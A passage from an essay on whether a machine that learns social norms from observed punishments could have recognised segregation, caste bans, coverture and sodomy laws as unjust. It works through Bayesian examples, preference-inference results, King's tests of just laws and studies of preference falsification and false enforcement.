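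| Belief at the start | After one punishment | After very many punishments |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong 50%, hostile 10% | Wrong 86%, hostile 17% | Wrong 91%, hostile 18% |
| Wrong 50%, hostile 60% | Wrong 62%, hostile 74% | Wrong 63%, hostile 75% |
| Wrong 5%, hostile 10% | Wrong 25%, hostile 50% | Wrong 34%, hostile 69% |

The last column assumes that the same authority keeps punishing the same act by people from the same group. Repetition rules out only the possibility that an impartial authority keeps punishing a harmless act by mistake. It doesn't help a learner tell whether the act is wrong or the punisher is hostile, because punishment is 80% likely in either case. Three learners with these starting beliefs could therefore watch the same arrests for years and still disagree.

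The designers of a machine built in 1900 would have had to choose its prior. They could have copied ordinary people's starting assumptions, but in a pilot for the 2023 study, participants who knew nothing about an authority leaned towards believing it was motivated by justice. A machine with that default would have begun near the first row of the table and treated the Birmingham police as just.

Ordinary judgments of wrongness could have been a worse source for the prior. Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) note that people who are unsure about an unfamiliar act may use cues such as the transgressor's race to decide whether it deserves punishment. A prior estimated from such judgments would already contain the prejudice the learner was supposed to detect.

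Training on newspapers would have produced conflicting answers. A machine trained on Richmond's white dailies in 1904 would probably have rated the streetcar company as trustworthy, and one trained on the Planet would have rated it as suspect. The designers would have needed an opinion about segregation to choose between the newspapers.

### Punishing one passenger and ignoring another

Some observations lead to conclusions that depend less on the prior. Suppose the authority sees a Black passenger and a white passenger do the same thing and punishes only the Black passenger. In this example, a hostile authority is hostile only to Black people and treats white people impartially.

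If the act is wrong whoever does it, either kind of authority will treat the pair this way 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). If the act is harmless, an impartial authority will do so about 5% of the time and a hostile one 76% of the time. A learner that starts with the prior in the first row of the table, which strongly favours the police, is 57% sure that the act is wrong after seeing one such pair, compared with 86% after a single punishment. After five pairs, its belief that the act is wrong falls to 0.4%, and its belief that the authority is hostile rises to 99.6%.

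But the calculation assumes that an act is equally wrong whoever does it, and defenders of segregation rejected that assumption. If the learner also gives a 10% prior to the hypothesis that sitting in front is wrong only for Black passengers, and divides the rest equally between "wrong for everyone" and "harmless", then after the same five pairs it assigns a 69% probability to sitting in front being wrong for Black passengers. An impartial authority enforcing such a morality would behave the same way as a hostile authority enforcing no morality, so the relative probability of the two depends only on the prior.

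A designer could prevent the machine from considering hypotheses that an act is wrong for some people but not for others, but some of those hypotheses are true. It is wrong for an untrained person to perform surgery and for a ten-year-old to drive a lorry. The designer would need to say which differences between people can matter morally, and people in 1900 disagreed about that.

The comparison also depends on describing the act as "sitting in front". If the act is instead described as "sitting in the other race's section", the arrests of white passengers make the police look even-handed.

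### Punishers who were sincere, frightened or on show

A judge who cares about justice and has no hostility toward the accused can still punish unjustly if the judge is mistaken about what is wrong. Radkani and Saxe's model leaves out this case, because the authority's calculation uses the actual wrongness of the act, as if the authority knew it.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a method that could help because it infers a person's false beliefs and biases along with their preferences. In the example with two kinds of authority, suppose that 10% of authorities are hostile and another 30% would sincerely mistake this act for a wrong one. A single punishment then raises the learner's belief that the act is wrong from 50% to only 70%. Allowing for false beliefs also means that a few actions often fit more than one set of preferences.

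The method can also go wrong when people punish out of fear. In the experiments, punishment by an ally was especially persuasive. A learner that followed this pattern would have given extra weight to the beating that Richard Wright's mother gave him for fighting white boys, because mothers are normally on their children's side. The model has no term for punishing someone to protect them from a harsher punisher.

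Authorities can also shape the evidence by choosing punishments for the impression they make. In *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022) added a term for reputation, the probability that a response will give observers the impression the punisher wants to give. They used it to reproduce the results of earlier experiments by other researchers. In one, people could spend up to $0.45 of a $0.50 stake to punish a stranger who had divided money unfairly. They punished more often and more severely when watched by someone who would later decide whether to trust them with money. In another, people became less willing to punish when the experimenters offered them a small payment for it, presumably because they did not want to look greedy.

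Officials in the segregated South had a similar interest in looking fair. Rosa Parks received a hearing and a $10 fine. A learner that inferred hostility mainly from the severity of punishment would have concluded that the court was not very hostile, particularly if it compared the court with a lynch mob.

### Can behaviour ever reveal a motive?

These corrections all add assumptions, and a mathematical argument shows that a learner needs some. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides the source of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward function can be paired with some planner that would have produced them.

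An officer who arrests Black passengers may want to keep order, or he may want to humiliate them. He may even want to help them and be so incompetent that he always does the opposite. Observing more arrests would not show which is true, because all three explanations would still be possible even if the observer knew what the officer would do in every situation.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to infer what someone wants. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. The explanation that an officer wants to help and always fails is therefore about as simple as the explanation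 that the officer wants to harm and succeeds. Other explanations are simple because they explain little, such as one in which the officer wants nothing and merely follows a fixed list of actions.

The observer has to add assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They regard their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without extra premises. A norm learner faces Hume's gap a second time, because even if it knew what an officer wants, it still wouldn't know whether sitting in front is wrong.

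One objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, which has made progress anyway. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and someone could invent equally empty pairs of those, such as a law that lists everything that ever happens. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the empty ones. Even if they are wrong about that, the reversed pair is still a problem. A machine that has to decide whether to trust an officer's judgment must distinguish an officer who wants to harm from one who fails to help, even though it could ignore that difference if it only had to predict arrests.

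Another reply is that people read one another's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. A designer could build the same assumptions into a machine. Radkani and Saxe's softmax rule, for example, includes the assumption that authorities mostly do what serves their aims, which rules out an officer who always does the opposite of what he wants. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour.

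Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried two partial solutions on simulated agents that moved around a grid and had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. One was to assume that an agent is close to rational. The other was to watch it first on tasks where its goal is known, learn its biases there, and then infer its goals elsewhere. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but it required a neural network to imitate the agent's planning, and the network's inaccuracy hurt the results more than learning the biases helped. Part of the answer would therefore still have to come from what is already known about human biases. *Human irrationality* (2021) also reports that, in earlier work, machines made better inferences when they had a more accurate model of how people behave.

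### Starting from murder

A learner can first watch people on tasks where the goal is known, and it might check punishers in a similar way. It could start with acts that are undisputedly wrong and see how the authorities handle them. In the American South, murder was such an act, at least under the states' own laws.

Suppose an impartial authority leaves 20% of murders unpunished, and one that is hostile to Black people leaves 95% of murders of Black people unpunished. A learner that starts out thinking there is a 10% chance the authority is hostile will put that chance at 92% after seeing three unpunished lynchings. If the same authority then arrests a Black passenger for sitting in front, the learner's belief that sitting there is wrong rises only from 50% to 52%. Similarly, Radkani and Saxe's participants changed their opinion of an authority most when it failed to punish a very harmful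 act.

This is much better than every earlier version of the learner, and its only moral assumption is that murder is wrong whoever the victim is. It would have worked better in 1900 than in 1955, when lynchings were much rarer and the learner would have had fewer cases to learn from. Some sheriffs may also have failed to act because they feared the mob. Even where it worked, the learner would only have stopped treating the arrest as evidence, and would still have been undecided about whether a Black passenger did anything wrong by sitting in front.

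### Judges in England, neighbours at Mahad

Hostility explains the punishment of homosexuality in England less well, because many judges and witnesses seem to have been sincere. Courts also punished men of high standing, such as the decorated officer Gilbert Nixon. A learner that gave extra weight to cases where people were punished by their allies would have taken these as especially strong evidence that sex between men was wrong, so joint inference could have made its conclusion worse.

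Comparing similar acts would have helped more, as it helped Wolfenden's committee. But the learner would have had to treat sex between men as the same kind of act as adultery or sex between women, neither of which was punished. The committee could do this because it asked what harm each act did to the public, but someone who thought the sex of the partners was what mattered would have rejected the comparison.

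The acts were easier to compare at Mahad, where Muslims and Christians drank from the same tank undisturbed. If drinking is equally wrong for everyone, the learner would soon have concluded that the higher castes were hostile to untouchables. The costly purification ceremony would have made the higher castes seem more just, because participants in the third of the 2025 studies judged an authority more just if its choice went against its own interests. But people can also make sacrifices for a cruel belief.

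The term for self-interest would have been more useful for the boycotts. If the learner's data showed that villagers would ruin any shopkeeper who sold food to a boycotted family, it could count avoiding ruin as a benefit of joining the boycott. Without that information, it would treat a shopkeeper's lost sales as a sign that the shopkeeper had joined on principle.

Even a well-informed learner of this kind could not have concluded that the people who drank from the tank were doing something admirable. In Radkani and colleagues' experiments, punishment never led participants to think the punished act was morally right. Radkani and colleagues write that their model would predict this only if observers believed that an authority may gain specifically from repressing right actions. Ambedkar, who thought the higher castes were defending their superiority, might have been such an observer.

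### When nobody punishes

Under coverture there was often no punishment to interpret, but in the model, doing nothing also counts as a response. The police in Blackburn found Edmund Jackson holding his wife in a house and left, and a learner could examine that choice.

Suppose an impartial authority ignores 20% of wrong acts and 95% of harmless ones, while one that favours husbands ignores 95% of husbands' acts, whether wrong or harmless. The learner starts out 10% sure that the police favour husbands. It then sees the police leave without punishing a man who has locked up his wife. If it was 50% sure that this was wrong, its confidence falls to 22%. If it was 95% sure, its confidence falls only to 85%, and its suspicion that the police favour husbands rises to 31%. It could have become 95% sure by seeing the police punish strangers who locked women up, provided that it regarded a husband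 and a stranger as doing the same thing.

The main rules of coverture are harder to fit into the model, because a court that treated a wife's contract as void was not punishing a wrong. A designer could still record the court's decision as a harm to her. If a learner had known that there was nothing wrong with an agreement like the one Caroline Norton made with her husband, and that courts enforced unmarried women's agreements, it would have inferred that the courts were biased against wives.

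That conclusion seems right, although the learner would have reached it by treating nullity as a punishment, which Hart had argued against. By the same calculation, the learner would also have found the courts biased against ten-year-olds, whose contracts they could also refuse to enforce. To tell the two cases apart, it would have needed to know that a ten-year-old may not understand a contract and that Caroline Norton understood hers.

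## Could the form of the rules have given them away?

Some tests of a rule require no view of what is good and no knowledge of what the people under it can understand. They examine only features of the rule's form, such as whom it binds, who made it and where else it exists. Such tests would suit designers who cannot agree about morality.

### Two tests from a jail cell

In April 1963, police in Birmingham, Alabama, jailed Martin Luther King Jr., a minister leading a campaign against segregation there, for parading without a permit. Several white clergymen had publicly criticised the campaign. In his reply, *Letter From a Birmingham Jail*, King (1963) explained how he could urge people to obey the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools while urging them to break segregation laws. He argued that people have a duty to obey just laws and to disobey unjust ones.

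King's main standard was moral and religious. He held that an unjust law conflicts with the law of God and degrades human personality, and a program could not apply that standard without a view of what degrades people. But he also offered two tests of form. A law is unjust if a "numerical or power majority" makes a minority obey it but is not bound by it, which he called "difference made legal". It is also unjust if the minority had no part in making it because it had been denied the vote.

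A program could run the first of these as a swap test, exchanging the names of the groups in a rule it has learned and checking whether the new rule is also in force. At the settings used for the Montgomery buses, the odds in favor of the rule that Black passengers may not sit in front reached 300 to 1. Swapping the groups gives the rule that white passengers may not sit in front. The odds of that rule start at 1 to 100 and fall to about 1 to 2.8 billion after ten white passengers sit there undisturbed, so the original rule fails the test.

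The program must also know which group is in charge. King wrote of a "numerical or power" majority, but an abridged text of the *Letter from a Birmingham Jail* has only "a majority". A program that followed the abridged wording and counted people would not have flagged segregation as unjust in the Alabama counties where most people were Black, or coverture anywhere, since there are as many wives as husbands. Counting each group's legislators and judges would work better.

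King's other test, the vote test, requires election records, which watching buses would not provide. For each rule, the program would compare the share of voters among the people who must obey it with the share among everyone else. It should count people who are registered, not everyone with a legal right to vote. According to King, some Alabama counties with a Black majority had no Black registered voters, although the Constitution had prohibited racial barriers to voting since 1870.

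Used alone, the vote test flags too many laws as unjust. It would flag even Alabama's law against murder, because Black people in those counties had no part in making that law either. A sensible program would therefore apply the vote test only to rules that have already failed the swap test.

Neither test would have identified the law that put King in jail as unjust. He thought requiring a permit for a parade was reasonable, but that the requirement became unjust when it was used to protect segregation. The wording was the same for everyone, so a learner could have found the injustice only by comparing how officials treated different marchers.

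### One rule, two descriptions

A defender of segregation could have replied to King that the Montgomery ordinance bound white passengers too. The rule "Everyone sits in the section assigned to them" predicts the same arrests as "Black passengers sit at the back", but it passes the swap test because it mentions neither race.

The program can partly remedy this by replacing every defined term with its definition. "The section assigned to them" then becomes "the front for white passengers and the back for Black passengers", and swapping the races changes who sits where. But some rules stay symmetrical however many terms the program replaces. For example, swapping "Black" and "white" doesn't change a rule that nobody may marry a person of another race.

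The Supreme Court once accepted that kind of symmetry as equality. In November 1881, an Alabama grand jury charged Tony Pace, a Black man, and Mary Cox, a white woman, with living together in adultery or fornication. For a first offence, a same-race couple faced a fine of at least $100 and at most six months in jail or at hard labour. An interracial couple faced two to seven years. Pace and Cox each got two years, the sentence for a same-race couple convicted a third time.

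The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *Pace v. Alabama* (1883). Justice Stephen Field reasoned that Alabama had punished both partners alike, so any discrimination was "against the offence designated and not against the person". Field compared the two people within the couple, whereas Pace's lawyer had compared the couple with other couples. A program that only swapped the races of Pace and Cox would have found no change in the sentence. If it had also tried changing just one person's race, it would have detected the unequal treatment that the lawyer objected to, because the sentence would have fallen from two years to six months at most.

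Virginia relied on Field's reasoning 84 years later. Mildred Jeter, whom the state classed as "colored", and Richard Loving, a white man, had married in Washington, D.C., in 1958 and gone home to Virginia. A judge sentenced them to a year in jail, then suspended the sentence on condition that they leave the state and not return together for 25 years. Virginia argued that its law treated the races equally because it punished both spouses. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument and struck the law down. The Court held that equal punishment did not excuse a law that defined the crime by race, and it found no legitimate purpose behind this one, only discrimination.

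The Court also noticed that Virginia banned interracial marriages only if one partner was white. A Black woman could lawfully marry an Asian man, and a learner that had seen a few such couples could have discovered that the law didn't forbid all marriages between races. It might also have noticed that any traceable Black ancestry made a person "colored", while someone otherwise white could have up to one-sixteenth American Indian ancestry and still count as white. This odd exception apparently existed because some prominent families claimed descent from Pocahontas.

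Virginia could have repaired these flaws by banning every kind of interracial marriage, but the Supreme Court said in a footnote that a ban treating all races alike would also have been unconstitutional. Justice Potter Stewart went further and wrote that no valid law can make an act criminal because of the actor's race. A program could easily check the form of a law against Stewart's rule, but only after somebody had listed race as a characteristic that the law must ignore. The judges could base that choice on the Fourteenth Amendment and its history. A designer in Alabama in 1883 would have had the same amendment, but the Supreme Court had ruled that Alabama complied with it.

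*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) describes a program with the same difficulty. The program applies Immanuel Kant's test that a person should act only on principles that everyone could act on. Each principle consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. "When short of cash, make a false promise to repay a loan" fails, because if everyone did this, nobody would lend. "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money" passes, because hardly anyone has that name. Singh admits that the program lacks the definition of morally relevant circumstances it needs. Without one, "When I am white, I will take a front seat" could also pass.

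*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) prevents race from being added as a circumstance by leaving circumstances out. The program replaces names with variables, so Karli's plan to deceive Jan for travel money becomes a world in which everyone who wants travel money deceives somebody. But the program also can't represent "when I have a licence" or "when I am infectious", and Olson leaves for later work the problem of how to add context safely.

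### Laws that name an act

Laws against homosexuality are even easier to describe as general. Texas made certain sexual acts a crime only between people of the same sex. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought this law treated people unequally. A man and a woman could lawfully do the same things, and the people likely to break the law were gay, so she concluded that it was directed at them as a class. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that the law applied to everyone, since no man or woman, gay or straight, could lawfully do these things with a partner of their own sex. He argued that Virginia's marriage law was different because legislators had designed it to maintain white supremacy.

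Scalia also pointed out that a ban on public nudity falls mainly on nudists, and he was right that this can't be enough to condemn a law. A program that flagged every rule that mostly burdened the people inclined to break it would flag the whole criminal code. But a ban on public nudity forbids everyone to do the same thing, whereas Texas forbade same-sex couples to do what it let other couples do. Scalia could answer that the partner's sex is part of what the act is, as kinship is in incest. The disagreement is about what counts as the same act, which a test of the law's form can't settle.

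O'Connor quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1949 argument that officials who must impose a bad rule on everyone will answer to many angry voters, but can safely impose it on a few. She was confident that a sodomy law applied equally to heterosexuals "would not long stand in our democratic society". But all fifty states outlawed sodomy until 1961, as Scalia noted in his dissent, and American laws had long covered different-sex couples too. A general law can last a long time if most voters don't expect anyone to enforce it against them.

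The English offence of gross indecency, created in 1885, covered only men, so swapping "men" and "women" changes the rule, and the program flags it. It would have been right to do so, but for the wrong reason, because Parliament could have made the law pass the test by sending women to prison as well.

### Children, drivers and people in quarantine

The tests also flag rules that most people would defend. Children may not drive, and neither may adults without a licence. Someone exposed to a dangerous infection must stay at home while the neighbours go out. Swapping the groups in any of these rules produces a rule that nobody enforces. Rewording them ("everyone must pass a test before driving") would make them look general, but a program that accepted such rewording would also have to accept "everyone sits in the section assigned to them".

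A program could also separate these rules from segregation by checking whether the people who made them could ever come under them. Every legislator was once a child, and any of them could fail a driving test or catch an infection, so they have reason to make such rules bearable. The program could estimate lawmakers' chances of coming under a rule from records of how people enter and leave each group, without deciding whether the rule is good. It would still wrongly group some reasonable rules with segregation. For example, aviation authorities restrict flying by people with severe colour blindness, which is usually inherited, so most of the officials responsible know they will never have it.

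The economist Friedrich Hayek proposed another condition in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). He thought that laws should not single out groups, but he allowed exceptions, such as rules about the blind or people above a certain age. He considered such a distinction probably acceptable if most people inside the group and most people outside it favour it. He called it a privilege if only the insiders favour it and discrimination if only the outsiders do.

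This works well for quarantine, provided that someone asks people before they know who will fall ill, but less well for the people with the most to lose from an unjust rule. King wrote that long oppression had left some Black Southerners so drained of self-respect that they had adjusted to segregation, and that a few in the middle class profited from it. A poll could have counted both groups as supporters. A learner would have had only people's behaviour, which reflected both agreement and fear.

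*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI systems should treat rules as shortcuts to what the affected people would agree to. For instance, a noise ordinance might not matter on New Year's Eve if every neighbour within earshot is happy to accept the party. An AI that asks what people would agree to doesn't have to depend on what frightened people say. But it has to simulate their answers, and an AI trained on Richmond's white newspapers might have simulated Black passengers who were content to sit at the back.

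Hayek conceded that rules binding everyone can still oppress, as when a fanatical religious group imposes on all of society restrictions that its own members are pleased to keep. He considered such cases rare and fairly harmless, and gave the Scottish Sabbath as an example. The ban on sex between men also fits his description, but it did serious harm. It bound the legislators too, but those who had no wish to have sex with men gave up nothing by passing it.

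### What other societies punish

A learner trained on many jurisdictions could discount rules that only some of them enforce. For example, it could multiply the penalty it attaches to breaking a rule by the share of jurisdictions that have the rule. Nearly every society punishes theft, so the penalty for theft would barely change.

In 1791, revolutionary France adopted a penal code that left out sodomy, while English courts could still hang men for it. From then on, a learner that studied both countries would have had good reason to doubt that every society needs to punish sex between men, although French police continued to arrest men for public indecency. Comparing American states would have raised a similar doubt about bus segregation, because most states outside the South had no law requiring it.

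Comparing states works less well for laws against interracial marriage. In 1967, 16 of the 50 states had one, so the rule would have kept 32% of its weight. The Supreme Court noted that 14 other states had repealed theirs in the previous 15 years. In the early 1950s, therefore, about 30 of the 48 states had such a law in their statutes, although California's highest court had already struck down that state's ban. A machine that followed the majority of states would have supported the ban in 1952 and opposed it in 1967. If it had compared only the eleven states of the former Confederacy, it would have found the ban in all of them in both years.

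The justices in *Lawrence* also disagreed about which countries to consider. The majority cited decisions of the European Court of Human Rights and noted that many other countries accepted the right of gay adults to have consensual sex. Scalia objected that the majority had ignored the many countries that still banned it, and that foreign views should not count anyway. A designer would have to decide which societies to include, and whether to give India the same weight as Luxembourg.

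Comparing societies' laws wouldn't have exposed an injustice that most of them shared. From French law, the learner would have reached the right conclusion about sodomy but the wrong one about marriage, because the Civil Code of 1804 required wives to obey their husbands. American agreement with English coverture would have added little evidence, since American lawyers had copied the doctrine from Blackstone, but a program that counted each state separately would have treated the copies as independent opinions.

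Slavery is the worst case. In 1750 it was lawful in the colonies of Britain, France, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands, in the Ottoman Empire, and in much of Africa and Asia. A learner would have found rules against running away from a master across most of the world it could observe, and would have given them great weight. It would have discounted the first laws against slavery as local peculiarities. The method discounts any new reform because few places have adopted it, and it discounts harmless local rules for the same reason. For example, most countries drive on the right, but a machine that therefore gave less weight to driving on the left in Britain would kill people.

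### Five tests on seven rules

In the table, "yes" counts against a rule.

| Rule | Does swapping the groups change it? | Were the people it binds unable to vote? | Were its makers safe from ever coming under it? | Do most of the people it binds object? | Do many societies lack it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segregated buses, Montgomery, 1955 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on sex between men, England, 1955 | Depends on the groups | No | Depends on the groups | Depends on the groups | Yes |
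| Caste ban at the Mahad tank, 1926 | Yes | Nobody voted on it | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Coverture, England, 1850 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Children may not drive | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | No |
| Unlicensed people may not drive | Yes | No | No | Probably not | No |
| Exposed people must stay in quarantine | Yes | No | No | Probably not | No |

The swap test flags nearly every rule, including all three defensible ones. For example, it flags the rules that let higher-caste residents drink from a tank untouchables had to avoid, and that gave a husband his wife's wages but gave her no claim to his. The English ban changes if the program swaps men with women, but not if it swaps gay men with straight men, because the law mentioned neither. In practice, the test detects rules based on status but doesn't separate the unjust ones from the rest.

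The vote test is less reliable. Some Black residents of Montgomery had managed to register, but officials kept most of them off the rolls. Gay Englishmen voted like other men, so the test would have missed the law that sent them to prison. The rule at Mahad was a custom that no legislature had passed. Women could not vote for Parliament while coverture was in force, so the test would have correctly flagged it. But husbands kept their immunity for rape until 1991, and the test would have missed it for the more than sixty years after British women gained the vote on equal terms with men. The test also flags the rule about children, who can't vote, but not the rules about adults without licences or in quarantine, who can.

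Three of these rules were imposed by people who could never be subject to them. White officials in Montgomery could not become Black passengers, the higher castes at Mahad were born into their castes, and no member of an all-male Parliament could become a wife. Whether the English ban on sex between men fits this pattern depends on whether its makers are classed as men, who could break it, or as men attracted to women, who would never want to.

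Most Black residents of Montgomery joined the bus boycott that began in December 1955, which is strong evidence that they objected to the seating rule. The people who volunteered for prison at Mahad are weaker evidence, since they had chosen to attend a protest. Most men who had sex with men presumably objected to the English ban, but most men overall did not. Few wives left any record of what they thought of coverture. Nobody polls young children about the rule against their driving, but adults who look back on it generally approve. Most adults accept licences and quarantine because they want protection from other people's driving and infections.

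The last column compares each rule with those of other societies. Most countries had nothing like the ban at Mahad, though a learner that compared only Indian villages would have found similar bans in many of them. France and several other European countries did not punish private sex between men in 1955. Nearly all countries restrict driving by children and people without licences, and isolate people who may carry dangerous infections. Coverture is marked "no", as those rules are, because so many societies put wives under their husbands' authority.

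A program could combine the tests and object only when swapping the groups changes a rule and the rule could never apply to its makers. That would catch segregation, the caste ban and coverture, and clear the three defensible rules. The result for the ban on sex between men would depend on whether the designer had told the program to sort people by whom they desire. The word "homosexual" came into use in English only in the 1890s, after Parliament had created the offence of gross indecency, so a designer at the time might not have had the category.

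## Would evidence of dissent have changed its conclusion?

Punishments are poor evidence of whether people object to a rule. Southern streetcar companies enforced segregation while petitioning against it. Richard Wright's mother beat him for fighting white boys because she feared what white people might do to him. A learner that treated each punishment as support for the rule would have counted the companies and Wright's mother as supporters of the rules they enforced. It might have done better if it had also read the petitions, pamphlets and testimony of the people whom the rules hurt.

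### Why people hide what they think

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's views in public because of social pressure. In his model, a person deciding what to say in public considers whether it will help bring about the policy they want, how other people will treat them for saying it, and how much they value speaking their mind. One person's statement rarely changes a policy, so they mostly choose between other people's approval and the satisfaction of being honest. Speaking honestly becomes less risky as more people speak out, because it is harder to punish a critic who is not alone.

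Suppose ten villagers all privately oppose a rule. One will say so whatever the others do. Two will speak once they have heard two critics, and the other seven each have a different threshold, from three critics up to nine. The first villager speaks, nobody follows, and an observer counts one critic and nine supporters. If one of the two cautious villagers then becomes slightly bolder and needs to hear only one critic, she speaks, the other cautious villager follows, and the rest join in turn until all ten are critics. A learner that inferred belief from public statements would estimate that support had fallen from 90% to zero, even though all ten villagers had opposed the rule from the start.

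Kuran devoted two chapters to caste. In Akerlof's model, villagers obey caste rules because they expect to suffer for breaking them. Kuran added that villagers can also punish someone for criticising the rules, so nobody finds out how many others would welcome a change. He also described how pretence can become sincere belief after a few generations. If nobody criticises caste in public, children hear only arguments in its favour, such as the doctrine that people earn their caste through their conduct in earlier lives, and the doubts their parents hid may never occur to them.

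The theory is hard to test on the past, because a theorist can always claim that villagers who stayed silent secretly disagreed. Nobody polled Indian villagers in the eighteenth century, but there are surveys from the United States in the twentieth.

### White Americans who misjudged one another

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people wrongly believe that most others support a norm. In 1931 the psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport surveyed white members of college fraternities about admitting Black students, as Isenberg and Brauer (2024) recount. Many members would have accepted students from excluded groups but thought the rest of their fraternity would not. Isenberg and Brauer point out that people then conform to the opinion they wrongly think is normal, and suggest that news media can cause the mistake by reporting acts of discrimination and rarely reporting support for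 diversity. A norm learner that recorded only sanctions would likewise miss disagreement with the norm.

The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman studied a much larger group in *Pluralistic Ignorance and White Estimates of White Support for Racial Segregation* (1975). He used a 1968 national survey that asked people whether they favoured desegregation, strict segregation or something in between, and how many white people in their area favoured strict segregation. About 18% of white respondents favoured it themselves, but about 47% believed that most white people in their area did. Segregationists were especially likely to think they were in the majority.

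These figures don't show that segregation had survived only because white people misread one another. Many respondents chose "something in between", which could cover a good deal of segregation. The survey also took place four years after the Civil Rights Act, so it is weak evidence about Montgomery in 1955.

Earlier polls suggest that white support for segregation in the South had been real. The sociologists Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley analysed surveys by the National Opinion Research Center and found that in 1942 only 2% of white Southerners thought Black and white children should attend the same schools. The figure was about 15% in 1956 and 30% in 1963. Acceptance of mixed seating on streetcars and buses rose faster over the same period, from about 4% to about a quarter and then to about half. Some people may have hidden their opinions from the interviewers, but nearly half of white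 Southerners would have had to do so for a majority to have privately accepted mixed seating in 1942.

A learner in Montgomery in 1955 would probably have been right to conclude that most white residents wanted segregated buses. It would have been less likely to notice that they were changing their minds. Arrests for breaking segregation laws became common during the protests of the early 1960s, when about half of white Southerners told interviewers they accepted mixed seating.

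### Enforcing a rule that almost nobody wants

People who disagree with a rule may also punish others for breaking it. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005), by Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy, models this behavior. Its title refers to Hans Christian Andersen's story about citizens who praise an emperor's non-existent clothes because they fear looking foolish. A few agents in the model, the true believers, sincerely support a norm. The rest, the disbelievers, oppose it with varying conviction.

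Each agent reacts to the agents it can see. The pressure on a disbeliever is the number of visible agents enforcing the norm, minus the number enforcing the opposite, divided by the number of visible agents. The disbeliever obeys if

pressure > S

and also starts enforcing the norm if

pressure > S + K,

where S is the strength of the disbeliever's conviction and K is the cost of enforcing.

In an invented example, 1,024 agents stand on a grid of 32 by 32, and each sees its eight nearest neighbours. The 32 agents in one row are true believers, and the rest are disbelievers with S = 0.2 and K = 0.1. A disbeliever next to that row has three believers among its eight neighbours, so the pressure on it is 3/8, or 0.375. This exceeds S + K, which is 0.3, so the disbeliever obeys the norm and begins to enforce it. Each agent in the next row then has three enforcing neighbours and does the same.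 The norm spreads one row at a time until everyone obeys it, although 97% of the agents oppose it.

If every agent could see all the others, the 32 believers would produce a pressure of only about 0.03, and nobody would give in. Centola and colleagues also found in their simulations that unpopular norms could take over when agents saw only their neighbours, but not when everyone saw everyone. Adding links between distant parts of the network made a takeover less likely, because agents with those links could see how little support the norm had elsewhere.

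The model assumes that disbelievers will punish under enough pressure. Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Macy tested an explanation for this in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009). They proposed that people who obey only because of pressure worry about looking insincere, and punish rule-breakers to seem committed.

In one experiment, participants rated wine samples after seeing ratings, supposedly from other tasters, that did not match how the wine tasted. Many conformed. Participants then saw that one taster had disagreed, and they rated the other tasters' abilities. Those who had conformed marked the dissenter down when others could see their ratings, but not when the ratings were private. A second experiment, in which participants judged a piece of academic writing, gave a similar result. In a third study, observers thought someone who had conformed and criticised the dissenter was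 more sincere than someone who had only conformed.

The third result explains why false enforcement works, and a norm learner would have been as easy to fool as those observers. It could partly protect itself by comparing what people punish in front of others with what they punish alone, but that is often impossible. A bus driver, for example, always has an audience. People in the experiments also risked only mild embarrassment over a wine, which is far less serious than the threat of lynching. If that was enough to make them disparage an honest taster, fear of a mob could presumably make people do much worse. Still, the Southern polls suggest that the white people who enforced segregation were not mostly pretending.

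### Challenges from below

Knowing that enforcement can be insincere would have made a learner less certain. To reach a better conclusion, it would also have needed evidence from people the rules harmed. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson draws on the abolition of slavery to explain why this evidence deserves particular attention, in both *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014) and *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2016).

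Anderson starts from the claim that power biases moral reasoning. People who command others and never have to answer to them easily mistake what they want for what they are owed. Thinking harder about moral principles does not correct this, because they apply the principles with the same bias. Defenders of slavery, for example, believed in rights and appealed to the right of property to justify owning people.

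Anderson thinks the bias can be corrected by contention, meaning practices that challenge people to justify how they treat others. These include petitions, pamphlets and testimony, as well as boycotts, strikes, lawsuits and revolts. Contention by the oppressed gives the powerful facts and arguments that they would otherwise ignore. It also shows that the oppressed are capable of claiming rights, a capacity their masters may have denied.

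Britain's campaign against slavery included all these forms of dissent. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his autobiography in 1789. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade, with about 390,000 signatures in total, and many families stopped buying sugar grown by enslaved people. In late 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rose in revolt. In 1833 Parliament passed an act to abolish slavery in most of the empire.

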